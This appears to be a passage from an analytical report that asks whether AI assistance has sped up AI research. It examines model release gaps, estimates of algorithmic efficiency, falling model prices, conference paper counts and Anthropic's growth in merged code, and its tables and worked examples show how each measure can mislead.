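Release dates look like a simpler way to tell whether a lab has sped up than a capability index, because analysts can disagree about the index's scale. Mollick (2026), a business-school professor who writes about AI, argued in June that if AI can improve itself even in a limited way, labs should start shipping models and products more often. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) checked the claim against release dates the same month and found that two labs were releasing models faster and three were not.

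### The gaps between releases

Releases have sped up most when counted across the whole industry. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) finds that the major labs together released a frontier model every 38 days in 2023, every 29 in 2024, every 14 in 2025 and every 8 so far in 2026. But the combined count also rises when more companies start releasing models. Ten labs that each release a model every 80 days together release one every 8 days, even if none of them has sped up.

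Releases therefore have to be counted lab by lab, with a rule for which models to include. In the table below, a model counts if it scored higher on the ECI than every earlier model from the same company. If a company released several such models on one day, only the highest-scoring one appears. The dates and scores come from Epoch AI, whose list ends on 13 August 2026.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 13 August |
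|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (14 Mar) | GPT-4 Turbo (9 Apr), GPT-4o (13 May), GPT-4o update (6 Aug), o1-mini (12 Sep), o1 (17 Dec) | o3 (16 Apr), o3-pro (10 Jun), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5 Pro (7 Oct), GPT-5.2 Pro (11 Dec) | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 Pro (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 Pro (23 Apr) |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (11 Jul), Claude Instant (9 Aug) | Claude 3 Opus (29 Feb), 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun), 3.5 Sonnet update (22 Oct) | 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun) |
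| Google | PaLM 2 (17 May), Gemini 1.0 Pro (13 Dec) | 1.5 Pro (14 May), 1.5 Pro update (24 Sep), 2.0 Flash (11 Dec) | 2.0 Flash Thinking (21 Jan), 2.5 Pro (31 Mar), 2.5 Pro update (5 Jun), 3 Pro (18 Nov) | 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), 3.7 Flash (13 Aug) |

This rule counts some very small improvements. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, and the August 2024 update of GPT-4o beat the original by even less. The margin of error on a single model's score is about three points, so a stricter rule counts a model only if it beats the company's last counted model by at least that much. The next table gives the average gap in days under each rule, with each gap assigned to the year it ended.

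| Company | What counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Any new company best | 129 | 72 | 44 |
| OpenAI | Better by 3 points | 322 | 120 | 67 |
| Anthropic | Any new company best | 147 | 80 | 49 |
| Anthropic | Better by 3 points | 156 | 133 | 99 |
| Google | Any new company best | 121 | 86 | 134 |
| Google | Better by 3 points | 248 | 140 | 268 |

(In 2023 the looser rule gives one gap of 29 days for Anthropic and one of 210 for Google, and the stricter rule gives none.)

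Under the looser rule, OpenAI and Anthropic both produced new bests about 1.6 times as often in 2026 as in 2025, while Google slowed down, as Mollick described. Under the stricter rule, Anthropic's speed-up falls to about 1.3 times and OpenAI's rises to 1.8 times, but OpenAI's 2026 figure averages only two gaps. Tunguz, an investor, applied a three-point threshold to Artificial Analysis' index and found that large steps at the frontier came about three and a half months apart. He also found no change since November 2025 in how often the major labs released models.

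The averages leave out unfinished gaps, and this matters more than the choice of rule. By 13 August OpenAI had gone 112 days without a new best, but its average of 44 days doesn't include that gap. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*) and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Epoch AI's list does not score either model, but both were new flagships and very probably company bests. Including them raises OpenAI's 2026 average from 44 days to 68, close to the 2025 average of 72. The speed-up that Mollick saw at OpenAI in June had mostly disappeared by November.

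Anthropic's average gap between company-best models remains shorter than in 2025. It released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, after Fable 5.1. If both were company bests, the average gap for 2026 is 58 days, or 50 if one other model also qualified.

Whether Google is releasing models faster depends on what counts as a new model. It released four versions of Gemini 4 in seven weeks, a pace that Kavukcuoglu credited partly to AI. But *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026) describes three of them as products for different uses: Carbon for hard problems that need long reasoning, Hydrogen for fast everyday work, and Neon in between. Google's average gap between new best models in 2026 is 61 days if all four versions count, but 105 days if only the first, Argon, does. The 2025 average was 86 days.

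### Why releases can speed up without AI assistance

A lab can release several models from one pre-training run. Pre-training is expensive and slow, while the later stages, known as post-training, can be much cheaper. Epoch AI bases its compute estimates for four DeepSeek models on a single pre-training run. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, R1 in January 2025, and updates to V3 in March and R1 in May. The best ECI score among them rose from 133 to 142 in five months, which is a real gain. Epoch AI also assumes that xAI's Grok 4 shares its pre-training with Grok 3, which came out three months earlier. A lab that switches from releasing one model per pre-training run to releasing one after each round of post-training will appear to have sped up, even if its researchers work at the same rate.

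More compute can have a similar effect by letting a lab train models in parallel. Suppose a model takes twelve months from first experiments to launch. A lab with enough chips for one project releases a model each year. If it quadruples its chips and starts a new project every three months, it will eventually release a model each quarter, although each one still takes twelve months. Release dates therefore show how often models come out but not how long they take to build.

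Competition may also affect release timing. OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day on 5 August 2025 and again on 5 February 2026. If both had picked working days at random, the expected number of shared release dates between January 2025 and August 2026 would be about 0.5, so two is a weak hint that they time launches to match each other. A company that releases a finished model early to answer a rival shortens the gap between its releases without speeding up development.

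A release count based on version numbers depends on how companies name their models. Almost 29 months passed between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and then OpenAI released GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 within eleven months. The numbering probably exaggerates the acceleration, because OpenAI also updated its models often in 2024, when it gave three versions of GPT-4o the same name. Some newer releases are mainly cheaper. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra to offer flagship-level ability at a fraction of the cost. A company's own account of its line-up can also be incomplete. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows model launches closely, complained that Google announced Neon as if Argon did not exist.

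### How a faster schedule changes the public record

Releasing more often can make public models improve faster for a while, even if the lab's rate of progress hasn't changed. Suppose a lab's best internal model improves steadily by one point a month, and each release is the best model the lab has at the time.

With yearly releases, the public model matches the lab's best on release day and is twelve months behind just before the next release, so the average lag is six months, or 6 points. With quarterly releases, the lag grows from zero to three months and averages 1.5 months, or 1.5 points. Switching from yearly to quarterly releases therefore brings the public model an average of 4.5 points closer to the lab's best. The table shows a lab that starts at 100 points and switches at the beginning of its third year.

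| Year | Releases | Lab's best, average over the year | Public best, average over the year | Public gain on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yearly | 106 | 100 | – |
| 2 | Yearly | 118 | 112 | 12 |
| 3 | Quarterly | 130 | 128.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 | Quarterly | 142 | 140.5 | 12 |

In year 3 publicly available models gain 16.5 points, which could make the lab look almost 1.4 times as fast, but in year 4 the gain is 12 again. The extra 4.5 points come only once, and even daily releases would add at most another 1.5.

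A fixed delay for safety testing would not change this result. If developers released every model two months after completing it, the public would always be two points further behind but would still gain 4.5 points from the switch.

The distortion affects charts that carry the best public score forward from one release to the next. A line fitted to the scores on release days would avoid it, because in this example the best public score equals the lab's best score on those days. But frequent releases can also distort that line, because periods with more releases have more points and so more influence on the fit. To address both problems, Epoch AI also drew a straight line between each record and the next and used one value per day, so that the number of releases in a month did not affect its weight. Epoch AI still found the acceleration.

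More frequent releases have had a small effect on recent scores. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 80 days in 2025 to 49 in 2026, which shortens the average lag by about 15 days. At 14 points a year, scores rise 0.6 points in that time. Anthropic's public scores rose about eight points a year faster after October 2025 than before, and more frequent releases account for less than one point of that increase.

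### How release dates can hide a speed-up

Longer delays before release can hide a speed-up completely. Suppose the same lab doubles its pace from 12 points a year to 24, and over the next year the delay before release grows steadily from nothing to six months. At the end of that year, the public gets the model the lab finished six months earlier, which is 12 points better than the last model from before the change. The public line has risen at the old rate all year, and the faster pace becomes visible only when the delay stops growing.

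Labs have reasons to hold models back. The public had no Claude model that scored as high as Mythos Preview until Fable 5 came out two months later. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that let the company offer it to everyone. If those safeguards take time to build, a more dangerous model may reach the public later, however quickly Anthropic trained it. Anthropic has also pulled Fable and Mythos models because of government directives, according to Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026).

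Even a single model's release date can be ambiguous. Gemini 4 Carbon came out 28 days after Argon was announced, but only 15 days after Argon became available to everyone.

A lab could also use a faster pace of development to make bigger improvements on an unchanged schedule, so the number of releases means little without the size of each improvement. Anthropic's new bests added an average of 3.1 ECI points each in both 2025 and the first part of 2026, so its releases became more frequent without becoming smaller. Google's average fell from 4.5 points to 2.0. Including size makes the comparison more informative, but multiplying the number of improvements by their average size gives the growth in the ECI. The release dates then add nothing to the index, and the result has all the index's problems with scale.

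### Dating models by internal availability

Release dates alone are weak evidence that AI assistance has sped up development. Anthropic's shorter gaps between releases are consistent with METR's finding of a faster pace there, but more post-training of each base model or a larger supply of chips could also explain them. OpenAI's return to its 2025 release rate is only weak evidence against a speed-up, since the company may have waited longer to release its best models.

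The date a model becomes available to a lab's own staff is a better measure than its public release date. Marketing, pricing and public safeguards affect it much less, and a lab can record it for models it never sells. From that date, staff can also use the model to help develop the next one, so any speedup from AI assistance should follow internal access rather than public release.

METR used internal dates for Anthropic's unreleased models but launch dates for the others, and mixing the two can exaggerate a speed-up. Suppose that staff get each model two months before the public does. If an unreleased model reaches staff a year after a released one did, the recorded gap is only ten months, because the released model is dated from its public launch. Progress then looks 1.2 times as fast as it was. The error is smaller over longer periods, and METR may have allowed for it, but the safest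 method is to use internal dates for every model.

Choosing an internal release date still takes judgement, because a lab might give staff an early version of a model before training is complete, or restrict a powerful one to a small group for weeks. If the lab starts sharing models with staff sooner, its internal dates will show the same kind of one-off gain as the public dates in the example. Outsiders can't see internal dates unless the lab publishes them. A list of when each model reached most staff would help outsiders check claims of acceleration, and would reveal much less about training methods than the material Anthropic redacted.

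## Whether algorithmic efficiency has improved faster since 2023

Capability scores and release rates can rise because a lab bought more chips. If AI assistance is also helping researchers find better methods and data, the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability should have started to fall faster.

### Measuring the fall in required compute

The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fit a line through them. For example, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt later open-source image classifiers and found that by 2019, matching the accuracy of AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute (cited in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmic progress in language models*). The required compute therefore halved about every 15 months, or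 fell 1.7-fold a year.

The method becomes unreliable when few models reach the chosen level. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about five times less training compute. A line through those two models implies that the compute needed falls fivefold every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year. Epoch AI's essay on efficiency treats this figure as an obvious outlier.

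The alternative is to fit one equation to many models at once. The equation predicts a model's performance from its size, training and date, and any improvement that size and training can't explain counts as better methods or data. This approach uses more of the available data but fails if the equation is wrong.

### The baseline from 2012 to 2023

The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues fitted such an equation to 231 language models. Each model's score was its error in predicting the next word in standard collections of text. The equation was

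L = A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the error, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants. More parameters or more text reduce the error. To include better methods, they assumed that each parameter and each word of training text became worth more every year, at a constant percentage rate.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the amount of training text (D), so the rates of improvement for parameters and text add up. Suppose better methods doubled the value of parameters every 24 months and the value of text every 12. Over 24 months, parameters would become worth twice as much and text four times as much, so the same result would take one-eighth of the compute. That is three halvings in 24 months, or one every eight months.

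The estimate from the real data was that the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about a 2.7-fold drop per year, with a plausible range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold, and researchers usually round it to threefold. Epoch AI has since recalculated the interval with updated data and found a much wider one, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold per year.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace had changed within the period by comparing the halving time before and after cutoff years from 2016 to 2020. The median halving time was shorter after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and said that their method, which used eleven years of data, lacked the statistical power to rule out a smaller one.

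### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in 2025, Ho and colleagues replaced next-word prediction with the combined benchmark score behind the ECI. They assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability a lab gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family share a training recipe and differ in how much compute they used, so any difference in their scores should come from compute. The average k was 0.168.

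Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a lab would have to raise ln F by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, which means using about six times as much compute (e^1.77). The compute required for a given level of performance therefore fell about sixfold a year.

This figure depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20, which gives a fourfold fall a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives a twentyfold fall. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and trusted the Llama 3.1 figure less. Their full range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall.

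The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper uses models from 2023 to 2025 and fits a separate line to the training compute needed to reach each level of Artificial Analysis' index. The median line falls 16-fold a year and a weighted average falls about 60-fold. The author's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold.

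The table sets these beside the other main estimates, mostly as Epoch AI's essay lists them.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in required compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
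| MIRI, 2025 | Some post-training as well | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

Labs have given rougher figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

### Whether the pace rose after 2023

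Central estimates of the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency have risen from threefold to between threefold and twentyfold. Yearly gains multiply, so two years of threefold improvement make a ninefold improvement, and Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year would mean that the pace had roughly doubled.

Much of the rise could come from differences in what the estimates count. The 2024 paper deliberately left out post-training, including reinforcement learning. Anthropic once estimated informally that post-training improved efficiency threefold a year. Multiplying that by a threefold gain from pre-training gives ninefold, close to Epoch AI's guess, even if pre-training gains have not sped up. Whitfill and colleagues, whose estimate covers mostly pre-training, still found a threefold yearly gain. Post-training may have improved faster than before, but nobody has a good estimate of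 its rate before 2023.

The arrival of reasoning models was also partly a one-off jump. Epoch AI estimates that on some benchmarks, reasoning improved early models as much as ten times more training compute would have. If ordinary improvements were worth threefold a year for two years and reasoning added a single tenfold gain, the total would be 3 × 3 × 10 = 90, or about 9.5-fold a year. That again looks like a doubled pace on a log scale, but the rate would return to threefold in the third year.

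Even if the pace had doubled, the measurements might be too imprecise to show it. If someone measured the recent pace as precisely as the 2024 paper measured the old one, each figure could be wrong by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. If the errors were independent, the ratio between the two figures could be wrong by a factor of about 2.3. A measured doubling would then be consistent with anything from a slight slowdown to a pace 4.5 times as fast.

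The actual estimates are less precise than that. Epoch AI's interval of 2-fold to 50-fold corresponds to a pace between about 0.6 and 3.6 times the old threefold rate. According to its essay, progress may have sped up in recent years, but how fast it was before post-training grew is uncertain. The public evidence makes a speed-up since 2023 more likely than not, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that the pace doubled.

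These estimates also end too early to test METR's finding about Anthropic, which concerns a change around October 2025. Cotra calculates that algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the growth of effective compute. If efficiency had been improving threefold a year, it would then have to improve 16-fold to 27-fold a year. MIRI's median for 2023 to 2025 is already 16-fold, so the same figure for 2026 would not show a speed-up. Testing for one would require measuring both periods with the same method.

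### Gains that grow with scale

The equations above assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested this by training small language models, changing one component at a time and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most changes saved less than half the compute.

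They then compared models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this pattern, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the transformer's advantage at about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and more than 350 times at 2023 levels. On this account, the advantage grew more than fourfold in six years simply because labs trained bigger models.

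A 2022 finding about how to balance a model's size against the amount of its training text also saved more compute at larger scale. This finding and the transformer account for 88% of the improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured in halvings of the compute needed. They reconstructed a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, while the 2024 baseline implies roughly 22,000-fold.

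If this is right, the measured pace depends partly on how quickly labs scale up. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and a lab that scaled up faster than that would appear to be improving its methods faster. METR is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up at Anthropic, so this also matters for interpreting efficiency there.

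The measured pace also depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the model runs for each word. Their efficiency improves about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't improve relative to ordinary transformers, which are always about half as efficient. A claim that efficiency is improving faster therefore has to specify its baseline.

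The experiments have serious limits. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations. The 2023 figures are for about 10^22, so they depend on the trend holding over a 100,000-fold increase in compute. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Scale probably explains less of the progress since then, because capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI's essay, better data is a more likely cause.

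### Data, distillation and reinforcement learning

Epoch AI's essay compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer model should need about a million times less compute for the same result. The two models' designs don't differ enough to explain a gain that large, so Epoch suggests that most of the improvement came from data. Labs now filter web text heavily, add text written by other models, and choose data that teaches the skills they want.

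Better data does improve efficiency, but some of the gain comes from compute that the measure doesn't count. In distillation, a lab trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The essay's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. By the usual measure, this is a gain of more than thirtyfold. But training DistilBERT required BERT, and together they used 103% of BERT's compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it doesn't necessarily help a lab reach a new one.

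This matters most for MIRI's estimate, which measures what MIRI calls "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly later models match a capability that an earlier model reached at greater expense. Later developers know that the capability is possible and can often train on the earlier model's outputs. Catch-up can therefore speed up even if the best models keep improving at the same rate as before.

Removing distilled models from the data solves only part of the problem, because labs often don't say which models they distilled. In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues left out the distilled models they knew about. Putting them back lowered the estimate only from about sixfold a year to fivefold, but some of the remaining frontier models may also be partly distilled. Many recent models also learned from machine-written text, and nobody outside the labs knows how much compute went into producing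 it.

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. According to Epoch AI's page *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 also scores higher, so the usual measure shows a large gain in efficiency. Part of that gain came from moving compute to a stage where it was more useful, which a lab can do quickly only once.

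Reasoning models also use more compute per answer. The definition of algorithmic efficiency counts only training compute, so a model that scores higher because it thinks for longer appears more efficient, even if it uses ten times as much compute per question. If labs have been shifting compute from training to answering questions, efficiency will have seemed to improve faster than it did.

### Secret compute and secret methods

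Leading labs rarely publish their training compute, so analysts rely on rough estimates or open models. That is why the 2025 value of k comes entirely from Meta.

Missing models can distort the trend as well as add noise. Suppose a closed model reaches some level of performance in January using 10 units of compute, a figure its maker never discloses. An open model reaches the same level in July using 40 units, and another matches it the following January using 5. The compute required actually fell twofold over the year, from 10 units to 5. An analyst who sees only the open models finds an eightfold fall in six months, from 40 units to 5, which is a rate of 64-fold a year.

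The 2024 paper also assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill argues that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true yearly growth might be as much as nine times slower. For example, if the labs with the biggest budgets also have the best methods, the equation can attribute gains from bigger budgets to better methods, or the reverse.

Reconstructions that add up published innovations, like the one by Gundlach and colleagues, miss unpublished methods. A secret method can still raise a released model's score, but an analyst can't tell how much of the score came from the method without knowing the model's compute. Any gains from AI assistance since 2025 are most likely to be unpublished, since the labs that use AI most heavily have strong commercial reasons to keep their findings secret. In public contests such as the nanoGPT speedrun,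 where volunteers compete to train a model quickly, the methods are all public but the models are far smaller than the labs' models.

A lab could avoid most of these problems by training its own models with last year's recipe and this year's at several matching sizes, counting compute the same way for each, and repeating the experiment a year later. The change in the gap between recipes would show whether its methods were improving faster, and the different sizes would show whether the gains depended on scale. Outsiders would see the result only if the lab published it, and Anthropic redacted its efficiency estimates from METR's report.

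### The falling price of using a model

Falling prices can look like evidence of faster research. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), the research group's largest study of prices, covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It finds that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. A summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), gives the example of a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

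This is the cost of running a finished model, which can fall for reasons unrelated to training efficiency. Epoch AI lists several, including smaller models that match older large ones, cheaper ways of generating each word, shorter chains of reasoning and better hardware. Companies can also cut their profit margins. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that a company can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

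*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score fell fivefold to tenfold a year. To try to isolate the part that comes from better methods, it then looks only at open models, to limit the effects of competition, and divides by the fall in hardware prices. About threefold a year remains. That is close to the baseline for training efficiency, but it measures something else, since a technique that makes a model cheaper to run may not make it cheaper to train.

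The estimates also vary with the method. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compiled 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. When each model's price was followed over time, as statistical agencies do for software, prices fell only about 10% a year. Adjusting for the quality of the models on sale raised this to about 52%. The price of a completed task did not fall, because reasoning models' word use grew faster than the price per word fell. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but it changed the quality-adjusted trend by 0.49 log points a year, about two-thirds of the trend's size.

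Even a perfectly measured price would be a poor guide to the speed of research. The price of reaching a given score tracks how cheaply companies can repeat something AI could already do, while the claim about AI assistance concerns how quickly they reach new capabilities. Reasoning models show that the two can diverge widely, since they sharply raised the best scores but also made each question more expensive to answer. The 13-fold yearly fall in price is also an average over several years, so it does not show whether research sped up during that time.

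Cheaper models could still contribute to a speed-up, because a lab can run more coding agents on the same budget. But the extra agents may not produce more research.

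## Whether researchers are producing more

If AI assistance has made researchers several times more productive, each should be producing more papers, code or discoveries. Outsiders can count all of these, but AI has also made papers and code easier to produce, so a higher count of either is weaker evidence of progress than it used to be.

### Papers per researcher

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at annual conferences. Two of the largest are NeurIPS and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The NeurIPS figures below come from the conference's fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025) and, for earlier submissions, from Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics*. The ICLR figures come from ICLR (2026) and, for 2023 and 2024, from *Record-Breaking Submissions* by the forum user root.

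| Year | NeurIPS submissions | NeurIPS registrations | Submissions per registration | ICLR submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,411 | 15,390 | 0.68 | – |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 16,382 | 0.75 | 4,955 |
| 2024 | 15,671 | 19,756 | 0.79 | 7,304 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | 26,382 | 0.82 | 11,603 |
| 2026 | – | – | – | 19,525 |

NeurIPS submissions doubled between 2022 and 2025, but registrations rose by 71%, so submissions per registration rose by only about 21%. Registrations are a crude proxy for the number of active researchers, since many people attend without submitting and most papers have several authors. Even so, there is no sign that the ratio began rising faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had already risen by 30% between 2019 and 2022, although the pandemic disrupted attendance in those years.

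Submissions to ICLR grew by 47%, then 59%, then 68% in 2026, when its pool of reviewers grew by only 18%. Either the same researchers are writing many more papers, or many of the new papers come from people who are not established researchers. ICLR's programme chairs attribute much of the rise to newcomers. They write that about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review for the conference. Submissions rose by 7,900 that year, so even if there had been no such papers in 2025, the roughly 3,900 in 2026 would explain only about half of the increase.

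Across the wider field, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) counted about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, up 6.3% from the year before. That was slower than the average growth since 2013, which was nearly 9% a year. The data end before coding agents came into wide use.

The best evidence on output per author comes from *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026), which analysed records from arXiv, the website where researchers post papers before peer review. Among authors who had posted a paper before 2020, the number of papers per year with each author's name on them rose sharply after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, their yearly output was flat. Authors new to the site showed no clear change either.

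The two ways of counting differ because teams have grown. Suppose two researchers each write one paper a year alone, then start putting both names on both papers. Each now has two papers a year instead of one, but the pair still produces two. Dividing credit among a paper's authors corrects for this but can overcorrect, because adding an author who contributed little reduces everyone else's share even though they did the same work. The true change probably lies between the two lines.

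Brand also found no increase in the number of figures, tables or theorems per paper. AI models checked 4,800 proofs for mistakes, and the error rate had, if anything, risen in 2025. Some of the errors were simple algebra mistakes that a current model could have caught, which suggests that many researchers were not yet using AI even to check their work. If so, the flat averages could hide large gains among heavy users, because Brand compared periods before and after a date, not people before and after they adopted AI.

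### What a paper count leaves out

A researcher who uses AI to save two weeks on a draft can submit sooner, or split one set of results into two papers, without having discovered anything more. AI also lets people with little training produce something that looks like a paper. For 2027, ICLR has limited every author to 20 submissions and new authors to one, which would be unnecessary if the number of submissions still reflected the effort behind them. Authors withdrew 5,042 of the 2026 submissions, about a quarter of the total, according to ICLR (2026).

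Acceptance rates don't show whether the additional papers are as good as earlier ones. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the conference accepted 24.5% of submissions, much as in previous years. Quality may have held up while the number of papers doubled. Or reviewers may accept about the best quarter of submissions whatever their overall quality, in which case accepted papers would grow as fast as submissions even if the extra papers were worse.

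Paper counts also miss most of the researchers in question. Companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, but only 11.5% of AI papers in 2024, by Stanford HAI's count. Industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 and six of the top 100 of 2024. Researchers at the leading labs could have doubled their output without changing the number of papers much, because their employers no longer publish most of what they find.

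### Eight times as much code

According to Anthropic, the amount of code each of its engineers merged per day barely changed from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. It reached about 2.5 times the old level at the end of that year, 5.8 times in early 2026 and eight times in the second quarter of 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged.

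How much more research this represents depends on how much other work each project needs besides code. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and every project needs a fixed amount of both code and other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If the other work doesn't speed up, even instant coding would only double the number of projects the researcher finishes, because the other work would fill the whole week.

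On these assumptions, though, useful code could not have risen eightfold, because twice as many projects need only twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers must therefore be using more code for each project, writing a lot of code that adds little, or both.

Kwa's analysis, which put the labour uplift above 2, starts from the more favourable explanation. Researchers can partly replace other work with code, for example by running ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. In the simplest form of Kwa's model, output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of other work. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

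Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other work, a quantity that economists call the elasticity of substitution and write as σ. If AI makes an hour of coding p times as productive, and researchers divide their time in the best possible way, the uplift is

U = (½p^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1))

and the amount of code rises by a factor of p^σ/U^(σ−1). (When σ is exactly 1, the uplift is √p.) Setting the rise in code to eight gives the value of p, and then the uplift.

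| How easily code replaces other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code can replace other work, because the effects cancel out. If code is a poor replacement, researchers move their time away from coding, so producing eight times as much code takes an enormous speed-up. If it is a good replacement, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough.

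The result depends much more on two other assumptions. Kwa assumes, with substantial uncertainty, that the original share of time spent coding was half, and treats a line of code in 2026 as equivalent to a line in 2024. In METR's randomized trial in early 2025, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per finished task when they could use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing Anthropic's figure by 1.83 leaves a rise of 4.4 times. Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as human code and that half of it might have very little value, which leaves about 2.7 times. The next table gives the uplift in the simplest model under each combination of these assumptions.

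| Rise in useful code | Coding was 30% of the work | Coding was 50% | Coding was 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4.4 times | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2.7 times | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The same eightfold figure is therefore consistent with an uplift anywhere from 1.3 to 4.3. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. One reason to favour the upper rows is that AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, but output was only 2.5 times the old level, so longer code alone is unlikely to explain the later rise to eight times. But as AI writes more, researchers have less time to read and trim its code, which could keep getting longer.

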